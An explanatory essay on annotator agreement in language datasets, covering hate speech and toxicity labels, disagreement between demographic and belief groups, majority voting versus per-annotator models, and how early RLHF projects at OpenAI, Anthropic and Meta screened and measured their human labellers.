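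Comparing pairs of annotators can also show where disagreement comes from. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), raw agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell from 0.62 to 0.39 in a round that introduced a new annotator. The two returning annotators found stigma in 25% and 30% of texts, and the newcomer found it in 67%. This comparison, unlike the overall score, shows that the newcomer applied the category differently. It does not show whose reading was better.

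### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Agreement between people also doesn't show whether each person would give the same answer twice. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reports an experiment in which 16 people labelled 50 items from each of four datasets, then relabelled them two weeks later. The tasks covered offensive language, sentiment, inference between sentences and whether a phrase refers to something. On average, annotators matched their own earlier labels 74% of the time and each other's labels 67% of the time.

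If everyone had the same tendencies and varied only from one occasion to the next, those two figures would be equal. So lasting differences between people account for only about 7 of the 33 percentage points of disagreement on these items. People would probably be more consistent on ordinary material, because these items came from those on which the original annotators had disagreed most. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who compared pairs of AI responses were highly consistent when they saw the same pairs again after a long delay.

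Annotators don't always give the same item the same label twice, and this limits how much they can agree with each other. Geiger and colleagues cite a study of 17 crowdsourced sentiment datasets in which no alpha for self-agreement was above 0.8 and some were below 0.5. Annotators whose self-agreement is 0.5 are unlikely to reach a threshold of 0.8 with each other, however good the guidelines are. *Consistency is Key* found only 56 papers that reported self-agreement, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language research.

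The experimenters hoped that self-agreement would help to explain disagreement, but their test did not support this. The idea was that annotators who disagree with each other but repeat their own answers probably hold different views, whereas if they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or the work careless. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. Their agreement with each other ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their categories did not match the annotators' patterns of agreement.

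Asking annotators to score texts again can also make agreement look better than it is. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts, many chosen because their first scores had been far apart. The correlation between the two annotators rose to 0.678, higher than the correlation between either annotator's old and new scores. Some of that rise would be expected by chance, because extreme disagreements tend to shrink on a second attempt.

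### The case for keeping a crude rule

Artstein still considers the consensus cut-off of around 0.8 reasonable, provided that researchers also examine what produced the overall score. Klie and colleagues consider the published cut-offs arbitrary, but they advise projects to set a target before labelling begins and suggest a value as high as 0.9.

A fixed rule is most useful when it makes people investigate. Without their cut-off of 0.67, Minish and colleagues could have called the score of 0.33 for "Perspective" fair and looked no further. Before paying for 35,136 labels, Barrett and Sherman (2019), in *Improving ML Training Data with Gold-Standard Quality Metrics*, revised their instructions for comparing legal sentences through five rounds of testing, until two attorneys reached an alpha above 0.8. They then tested the labellers twice a week and had experienced attorneys review the disagreements.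 Agreement became steadier over the next three months, which suggests that the labellers were still learning after they passed the initial test. Barrett and Sherman came to doubt that one scale could suit every task, but the cut-off had given them a reason to keep revising the instructions.

A shared cut-off also lets outsiders spot weak data without relying on how the authors describe it. This works only if the paper reports a score, and nearly half of the papers with human annotation in Klie and colleagues' survey did not. Requiring every paper to report agreement for each category, with a confidence interval, would probably expose more careless work than enforcing a cut-off of 0.67 or 0.80 on papers that already report a score.

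## Hate speech labels and disagreement between groups

Agreement between annotators who label hate speech is often well below an alpha of 0.67. Researchers and companies have built hate speech datasets anyway, because social media platforms receive far more posts than their staff could read. Hate speech usually means abuse that targets people for a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, but most definitions leave readers to decide what counts as abuse.

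### Agreement with and without a definition

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) collected 541 German tweets about refugees for *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*. Six researchers who knew the published definitions divided the tweets among themselves so that two people labelled each one. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.38.

Researchers asked 56 internet users to judge 20 tweets to test whether a definition of hate speech would improve agreement. Of these users, 25 saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. All of them said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Alpha, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the definition did not consistently raise it. But the definition did make users more willing to ban tweets. Those who saw it would have banned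 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% for the others.

Although individuals disagreed, the two groups ranked the tweets in much the same order. The share of users who called a tweet hate speech in one group correlated at 0.895 with the share in the other. A standard formula explains how this can happen when alpha is so low. If k annotators label each item, then

reliability of their average = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

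With an alpha of 0.2, the average of 25 people's answers has a reliability of 0.86 and the average of 31 people's has 0.89, so the two averages should correlate at about 0.87. One person's label did little to predict another's, but the average of a large group could measure how hateful a tweet seemed to people in general. Ross and colleagues suggested that software should perhaps predict a degree of hatefulness instead of a yes or no.

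### From votes to toxicity filters

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) relied on the same effect. The researchers, who worked for the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had crowd workers judge whether each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack. At least ten people labelled each comment. The researchers had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the highest agreement, but alpha was still 0.45. They described their method as suitable for properties that workers can label with "high levels of inter-annotator agreement", but accepted 0.45 because it was in line with other crowdsourced studies of abuse.

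The formula above gives the average of ten such labels a reliability of 0.89. This seems the best argument for using data that fall below the threshold, since another ten workers from the same pool would give much the same average. Averaging doesn't help groups that are scarce in that pool, because the other workers will outvote them in every new sample.

Wulczyn and colleagues turned the ten labels into training data in two ways. If seven of ten workers saw an attack, one method recorded the majority verdict, "attack", and the other recorded the share, 0.7. With the best design, training on the shares instead of the majority verdicts raised the correlation between the program's scores and the share of workers who saw an attack from 0.59 to 0.68. It also made the program slightly better at predicting the majority verdict.

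Many other projects kept only one label per post. HateXplain, a widely used dataset, sorts posts into hate speech, offensive and normal, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports agreement of 0.46 for it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the dataset's 15,383 training posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, annotators were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", so they all disapproved of the post but differed over its severity. These figures don't identify the people whose values were outvoted.

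The best-known toxicity filter grew out of the collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia. Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service that gives a short text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that the API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. They found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 29 of these, researchers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and in 61 to evaluate language models.

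Researchers often used their own cut-off to convert the score into "toxic" or "not toxic", which hid possible disagreement about the text from readers. The labels also did not match the published definition. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its annotators could apply the label if a comment met either part of that definition.

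In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot trace such errors because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were. The *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* for Jigsaw's Perspective API gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

### Eight annotators against two

A majority vote can remove one group's judgement. In an invented example, ten people label 100 comments, and two of the ten belong to a minority that some of the comments target.

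| Comments | The two targeted annotators | The other eight | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 open threats | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| 30 remarks that hint at a stereotype | Hateful | Not hateful | Not hateful |
| 60 harmless comments | Not hateful | Not hateful | Not hateful |

On each of the 30 disputed comments, 29 of the 45 pairs of annotators agree. Raw agreement over all 100 comments is 0.89, but alpha is 0.60, which is below both of the usual cut-offs. If the project drops the two annotators who agree least with the others, alpha rises to 1.

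Dropping the two annotators does not change the majority labels. A filter trained on those labels would still learn to pass 30 of the 40 comments that the targeted annotators consider hateful, but the dataset would look perfect because it would no longer show that anyone objected.

Aroyo and Welty's method keeps outvoted workers who agree with each other, so it would keep these two, who flagged the same 30 comments. If each had flagged 30 of the 90 non-threatening comments at random, they would have both chosen only about ten of the same ones. The method protects a minority only if at least two of its members flag the same comments.

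### Beliefs and identity

In 2016 Zeerak Waseem compared hate speech labels from feminist activists with labels from crowd workers. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that the crowd workers labelled more text as hate speech than the activists did, even when both groups had received training. The activists may have been better at recognising harmless uses of offensive words. But the two groups differed in politics as well as knowledge, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered.

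*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured annotators' beliefs directly. In the first study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five used African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swearing. The annotators also completed questionnaires on seven attitudes. The table shows how three traits correlated with ratings of racism.

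| Annotator's trait | Anti-Black posts | Posts in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |

Based on the squared correlations, racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation between annotators on the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% on the posts in African American English. Some of the link with the anti-Black posts is almost true by definition, because the questionnaire measured resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality, and some of those posts expressed the same opinions, such as a complaint that there is no white history month. People who agree with a statement are unlikely to call it racist. The link is still a serious problem for anyone who trains a filter on these annotators' labels.

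Annotators' ratings differed less by race than by belief. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 on average and white annotators rated them 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate African American English as more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference.

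In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Conservative annotators rated the posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive and more racist. Sap and colleagues then compared Perspective's scores for the anti-Black posts with the annotators' ratings of racism. The correlation was 0.29 for annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and Sap and colleagues called the comparison a pilot.

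Later studies confirm that group membership matters, though its effect can be small and varies in direction. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), people outside a group rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did. For content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, outsiders rated it as more toxic than members of those groups did. In those cases a majority of outsiders would tend to remove too much content, the opposite of the invented example.

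*Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) describes an experiment with supporters and opponents of vaccination. Participants flagged 55.3% of abusive comments aimed at their own side and 49.4% of those aimed at the other side. They flagged 52.4% of abusive comments overall and 1.6% of critical ones, so whether a comment was abusive affected flagging far more than which side it targeted.

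### Chatbot safety

As companies released chatbots, researchers began asking people whether a chatbot's answers were safe. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups. Each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. Most such projects use three to five raters per conversation. The raters answered 16 safety questions, covering harm, bias, misinformation and other concerns, and a "yes" to any question meant that the rater judged the conversation unsafe.

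Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The check targeted behaviour rather than unpopular opinions, but it still changed the mix of raters. They report that it removed 14 of the 61 men but only five of the 62 women, and six of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. The excluded raters may well have been careless, but a project that recruits a balanced group should check the balance again after filtering for quality.

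The remaining 104 raters called a conversation unsafe about a third of the time. Google's safety experts had also labelled every conversation, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of them.

| Experts' label | Crowd's majority label | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Safe | 30% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 4% |

Part of the gap may come from the voting, since the majority label would be "safe" even if 40 of the 104 raters found something wrong. The experts write the company's rating guidelines and were probably applying a policy that the crowd had never seen, so the 34% is not the crowd's error rate.

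The dataset gives less support to simple claims about demographic groups. Aroyo and colleagues found that some traits influenced ratings more than others, and that which ethnic group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while white raters were the most likely to share the most popular answer. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) estimated how combinations of traits affect such ratings, but a hundred raters, though plenty for studying one conversation, are too few for studying many overlapping groups. For one small group the estimate was close to zero, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.8, so the group could have differed greatly from others in either direction.

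### Enforcing one policy or recording many views

Whether low agreement is a fault depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive tasks, in which annotators apply one written policy and set their own opinions aside, from descriptive tasks, in which they report their own opinions. If two people disagree in a prescriptive task, one has misapplied the policy or the policy is unclear, so agreement is a fair test of the annotation, but in a descriptive task both may have answered correctly.

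They showed the difference with 200 tweets and 60 annotators, whom they assigned at random to three groups of 20.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

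As in the German study, a short definition did no better than asking for personal opinions, probably because people fill the gaps in it with their own views. The detailed guidelines raised kappa to 0.78. A project can therefore get near the usual thresholds even on hate speech if it writes down enough rules, although high agreement isn't evidence that the rules are good.

Prescriptive labelling is easiest to justify for a platform that has to enforce its rules. Two users who post the same remark should get the same treatment, whoever reviews it. Written guidelines also let outsiders see and challenge the policy, whereas nobody can inspect the private standards behind a majority vote. The difficulties lie mainly in writing the rules. Even Facebook's guidelines, which ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, must leave some cases to judgement. More seriously, someone has to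 choose the policy, and if the minority in the invented example has no part in writing it, annotators may agree perfectly when applying rules that ignore the 30 remarks.

Descriptive labelling suits researchers who want to know what different people find hateful, and platforms that want to know how users would receive a decision. It can show which posts nearly everyone condemns and which divide people along group lines. Its main drawback is that a representative picture of opinion on each post may take dozens or hundreds of annotators. It is also hard to separate sincere disagreement from mistakes, because there is no policy to check a label against. The result is a spread of opinions, which a platform can't use alone to decide whether to remove a post.

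Röttger and colleagues think most language datasets unhelpfully mix two aims, applying one rule consistently and recording how opinions differ. The Wikipedia project seems to be one of them. It asked workers whether a comment contained a personal attack without giving them a detailed policy, then tested its classifiers against the majority's answer as the correct label. Its alpha of 0.45 is too low for a dataset meant to apply one rule, and ten anonymous workers per comment are too few to describe how opinions differ between groups.

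### Models that keep each annotator's view

Researchers have also built models that can be trained without first choosing a single label for each text. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), train one network that learns shared features of the language but predicts each annotator's label separately. A developer can still combine these predictions into a single label. Röttger and colleagues report that such models predicted the single label better than models trained on that label alone.

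One reason may be that majority labels can be inconsistent. Suppose two nearly identical insults go to different groups of three annotators. If two people in the first group have a strict standard and only one in the second does, the first insult is labeled hate speech and the second is not. Each annotator has been consistent, but a program trained on the majority labels has to learn to treat the two insults differently.

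Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let a developer decide whose predicted labels count:

1. The developer specifies a jury, for example ten seats, six of them for women.
2. The system fills the seats with annotators from the dataset who fit the description.
3. A model predicts how each juror would label a new comment.
4. The system repeats this with other jurors who fit, averages each jury's predictions and reports the median of those averages.

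If members of the targeted minority held six of the ten seats in the invented example, and the model predicted their labels correctly, the jury would flag all 30 disputed remarks; if they held two, it would pass them. Jury learning leaves the choice of jurors to the developer, but the developer has to make it openly. In an ordinary majority vote, the outcome depends on who happened to sign up for the work. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, argues that majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. That is plausible where such people dominate the pool, but pools vary. The annotators in Sap and colleagues' first study were 85% white and slightly over half women, while only about a quarter of the DICES raters were white.

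### Whether demographics predict labels

Representing a group would be much cheaper if software could predict a person's labels from age, gender, race and education. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), using 147,297 labels from five datasets, including DICES. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict an individual's label from the text, with or without information about that person.

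For annotators whose other labels were in the training data, demographic details improved the predictions a little. An arbitrary ID number for each annotator improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID brought no substantial further gain. For new annotators, demographics barely improved the predictions over using the text alone.

The small gain for familiar annotators was misleading because it came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, such as the only Asian woman in her sixties with a college degree. The description identified them individually, so the model could learn one person's habits without learning anything about the group. There was no consistent gain for annotators who shared a profile with others.

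Orlikowski and colleagues used only American annotators and four traits, and they cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics predicted labels better than annotator IDs did. On balance, the evidence is still against using demographics as a substitute for asking people. Sap and colleagues' results suggest one reason, since annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts much better than their race did. Jury learning partly avoids the problem by filling each seat with someone whose labels were in the training data, but this works only if enough people from the group took part.

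Two papers seem to disagree about whether annotators' demographics matter. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined comments that split annotators into opposing camps and found that ethnicity and gender consistently explained part of the split. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language. In the two they analysed in full, no annotator trait had a clear effect on ratings overall, and most of the clear effects came from the wording of the comments.

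These findings are compatible, because men and women might disagree sharply about a few comments and still give the same average rating across thousands. Maurer and colleagues found some effects that depended on both the annotator and the comment. In one dataset, the number of hateful words in a comment made more difference to older annotators' ratings than to younger ones'. Their method also shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could miss modest differences between groups. A project is therefore more likely to find disagreement between groups if it looks at particular kinds of comment than if it compares overall averages.

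Members of a group also disagree among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, which studies slurs reclaimed by the communities they target, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders doesn't capture the range of views within a community. One gay annotator may welcome a word that another finds painful, so the answer from a single jury seat for "a gay man" could depend on who fills it. *Beyond Majority Voting* instead groups annotators by how often they agree with each other. This can identify people who share a standard without assuming that demographics explain it, but a developer would still have to decide which group's standard to apply.

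## Choosing the people who trained early AI assistants

An AI assistant has to write its own text, and its developers can't list every good answer in advance, so researchers began paying people to compare a model's answers. They then trained the model to produce the kind of answer people preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In several early projects, the labellers agreed too rarely to meet even the lower cut-off from the television study. The developers still trained their assistants on the data, and OpenAI and Meta applied an agreement test to the people they hired.

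### How comparisons become scores

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. That makes it fluent, but continuing a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, divided the remaining training into three steps:

1. Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them.
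2. Labellers rank several answers that the model has written to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. To connect these numbers with people's choices, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking things from paired comparisons:

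probability that a labeller prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a labeller will prefer A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point more than B, and to 95% if A scores three points more. The penalty for each recorded choice is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller chose. The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the shares of labellers who chose each answer. If 60% of labellers prefer A, the best score for A is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B's.

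A score difference of 0.41 can come from two different situations. Every labeller might find the answers about equally good and pick A slightly more often, or 60% of labellers might strongly prefer A because it is blunt while 40% strongly prefer B because it is tactful. The reward model has one score per answer and no record of who chose it, so it represents both situations as a small difference in quality. In practice most comparisons had only one labeller, so the training data rarely included a split vote on a single pair. It did include similar pairs on which different people had made different choices, which has much the same effect.

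The last step of training can turn this small difference into a large one. To stop the language model from drifting too far, the algorithm subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model that imitated the labellers' answers. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best model under this rule satisfies

new odds of writing A rather than B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

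Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. With a difference of 0.41, the rule would multiply the odds of the blunt answer by hundreds of millions. Real training shifts the odds in the same direction, though by far less, so the 40% who wanted tact may hardly ever get it.

### The InstructGPT screening test

Ouyang and colleagues, mainly at OpenAI, used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They wanted labellers who could recognise harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, so they tested applicants in four ways.

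| What applicants did | How the researchers judged it | Soft cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings | Agreement with the researchers' own labels | 75% |
| Ranked several model answers by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' own labels | 75% |
| Wrote answers to sensitive prompts | Score from 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Named the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | Subjective | None |

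The researchers included the self-assessment because they could not legally hire people by demographic group but wanted a team whose members could together cover many areas. They made the final choice subjectively, so an applicant just below a cut-off could still get the job.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 14 were under 35 and 17 had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of those who gave a nationality, and Americans 17%. The team's small size made it easier for the researchers to write detailed instructions, answer questions in a shared chat room and correct misunderstandings, but they acknowledged that the team did not represent everyone the model would affect.

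The screened labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues called quite high. A second group, recruited from the same companies without a screening test, evaluated the models but did not produce training data. This group agreed 77.3% of the time. The stated margins of error are 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points, so chance is not an obvious explanation for the gap. The two groups may have compared different answers, some of which were easier to tell apart. These figures provide no evidence that screening raised agreement on ordinary comparisons. Screening may have mattered more for sensitive prompts, but those were only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model.

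The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened labellers did. In another test, the researchers divided the screened labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training data and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. Neither test shows what people outside these labelling companies would have preferred.

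### Stricter and looser selection

OpenAI had reason to check its labellers closely. In an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people comparing summaries tended to prefer those that copied sentences from the original, and the model learned to copy. The same people could not have discovered this problem by evaluating the finished model, because its summaries matched their preferences. The paper called that kind of evaluation "perilous".

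In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. During paid training, new labellers sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with them. They then used shared questions for 10% to 20% of each labeller's work, discussed disagreements, and fired the weakest performers.

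Across the training data, labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. On a subset that the researchers had also labelled, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures leave out comparisons on which someone had no preference, so they probably overstate agreement on the full set. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. Researchers reached about 95%, but only on comparisons they had discussed with each other.

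Anthropic took almost the opposite approach, mostly letting crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its answers, so they selected workers by spot-checking their writing. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter anyone by agreement. When they later checked about 320 comparisons, researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues called this poor, but suspected that the sample was unusually hard.

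Bai and colleagues tried having workers review each other's conversations, but the agreement scores were a bad guide to quality. Workers who discussed difficult topics often scored lower, because it was harder to say which answer was better. A company that dismissed people with low scores would have lost some of those who explored the hardest material. Bai and colleagues also hoped for a "wisdom of the crowd", but when they chose whom to keep, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

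Meta's tests were the strictest of the four. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes Meta's assistant of that name, lists four tests for people applying to work on its data:

1. A timed test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing.
2. A test of 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing them. Applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers.
3. A test of 31 questions in which applicants graded and ranked answers. Members of Meta's team had answered the questions first, and applicants had to match the team's preferences on more than 26, which is at least 87%.
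4. A writing test in which applicants answered at least six prompts.

Meta also asked its labellers how much better the preferred answer was, and trained its reward models to leave a larger gap in scores when a labeller called an answer "significantly better". This separates strong preferences from weak ones if labellers agree on which answer is better. But if half the labellers call answer A significantly better and half say the same of answer B, the two answers get equal scores.

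One cause of disagreement was that labellers had to weigh several qualities at once. A detailed answer to a dangerous question may be more helpful but less safe than the alternative. Meta therefore collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which used a similar separation, reports that crowd workers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference, 69.0% when they judged only helpfulness and 66.5% when they judged only safety. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference was therefore probably about how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

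### The same rates as kappa

These percentages are raw agreement. If a labeller has two options and each is equally likely, chance agreement is 0.5 and

kappa = (rate − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2 × rate − 1

If annotators would agree 50% of the time by chance, an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46, and a rate of 63% gives 0.26. That assumption is reasonable for paired answers as long as annotators don't favour one position on the screen. The results are approximate for InstructGPT, because its labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time and could record ties.

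| Project | Whose choices | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Labellers with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened labellers with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened labellers with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Workers with researchers | 63% | 0.26 |
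| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Workers, one overall preference | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Workers, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 0.38 |

A kappa of 0.667 requires raw agreement of about 83%, and a kappa of 0.80 requires 90%. Every row is below 83%, so under the 1969 policy the television researchers would not have used any of these data, even for tentative conclusions. An applicant could pass OpenAI's ranking test with 75% agreement, which is a kappa of about 0.5.

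*Llama 2* does not fit in the table. It reports agreement of 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a relative of AC1 for ordered scales, among people who compared finished models on a seven-point scale. These values do not show how well Meta's labellers agreed on the training comparisons.

### Why developers used the data anyway

Developers wanted a reward model that was right on average, and this does not require every comparison to be right. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better and that each labeller independently finds it with probability q. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

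rate = q² + (1 − q)², and kappa = (2q − 1)²

On these assumptions, labellers who agree 73% of the time are right about 84% of the time. To reach a kappa of 0.667, they would have to be right about 91% of the time. That is a real difference in quality, but in both cases labellers pick the better answer in most comparisons. Random mistakes shrink the gap between the better and worse answers' scores without reversing it, and a developer can make up for this by collecting more comparisons.

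When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, but they usually spent the money on more comparisons with one label each. Leaving out workers with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. At Anthropic, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than did the crowd workers whose choices it had learned from, apparently because it averaged out some of their individual mistakes.

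Averaging works only for mistakes without a pattern, as Reidsma and Carletta's simulation of classifiers had shown. Bai and colleagues noticed that workers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work, probably because few workers checked them. If most workers make this mistake, more comparisons will only strengthen the reward model's tendency to give answers with invented sources higher scores. Workers in the 2019 project made the same kind of mistake when they preferred copied sentences, and neither mistake would necessarily lower agreement.

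Most comparisons had only one labeller, so a developer could not check agreement on each of them. It also could not drop an unreliable category, as the television researchers might have done, because the task had only one basic question: which answer is better? OpenAI and Meta instead measured applicants' agreement on a small set of questions and then trusted the other choices of those who passed. Agreement was now a test of the labeller rather than the data, and the judgements of applicants who failed never entered the dataset.

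### Consistent labellers or like-minded ones

The best defence of screening labellers is that a company with a written policy needs people who can apply it. If the policy treats insults based on religion as harmful, a labeller who misses them is making an error, and rejecting that person does not exclude a legitimate view. Röttger and colleagues described this prescriptive kind of task for hate speech. The 2019 summaries also show the risk that researchers and labellers can have different ideas of quality without anyone noticing in time.

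However, the policies left many choices to the labellers. OpenAI's instructions for evaluating InstructGPT told them to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and to use their best judgement. In such cases the researchers' labels reflect their own taste, and an applicant who disagrees has not broken any rule. Suppose a test with a 75% cut-off has 100 comparisons, of which 70 have a clear answer under the policy and 30 are matters of taste. An applicant who gets all 70 right must still match the researchers on at least five of the other 30 to pass.

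| Applicants | Match on the 70 clear comparisons | Match on the 30 matters of taste | Overall match with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% who share the researchers' taste | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 40% with the opposite taste | 90% | 10% | 66% |

The two groups apply the policy equally well, but on average only the first passes. Two applicants picked at random would agree on about 73% of the comparisons before the test, and two of those who passed would agree on 82%, which raises kappa from 0.46 to 0.64. The team would look more reliable to the company, although the test had excluded people for their point of view and not for carelessness.

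It is unclear how much of this happened at OpenAI. The screened labellers agreed less than the unscreened ones, contrary to what the example would suggest, and both groups favoured InstructGPT to a similar degree. The written instructions may have had more influence than the selection. OpenAI told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and InstructGPT's answer to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin was that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the instruction partly caused such hedging. Labellers who followed it faithfully would still have passed any test of consistency.

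The cut-offs were also demanding for questions of taste. Researchers on the summary project agreed with each other 73% of the time, so if OpenAI had used a 75% cut-off there, a typical researcher would have narrowly failed a test marked by a colleague. Meta's 87% seems attainable only if its team chose questions with fairly clear answers. That would be sensible, since the test would then check whether applicants understand the policy without requiring them to share the team's preferences. A company could also report agreement separately for questions with clear answers and questions of taste.

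Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of the labellers, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers whose prompts supplied most of the material for the reward model. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which tilted the group towards people in the employees' networks. The paper's authors said they were not claiming that any of these people were the right source of preferences, only that the method could fit a model to a particular group.

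### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can debate InstructGPT's screening because OpenAI published the criteria, the cut-offs and a survey of the labellers. Companies have since become less open about their models in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose, including where they get new human-made data and what instructions they give the people who produce it. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Anthropic's by 5. Part of the fall may come from the questions and companies added to the index.

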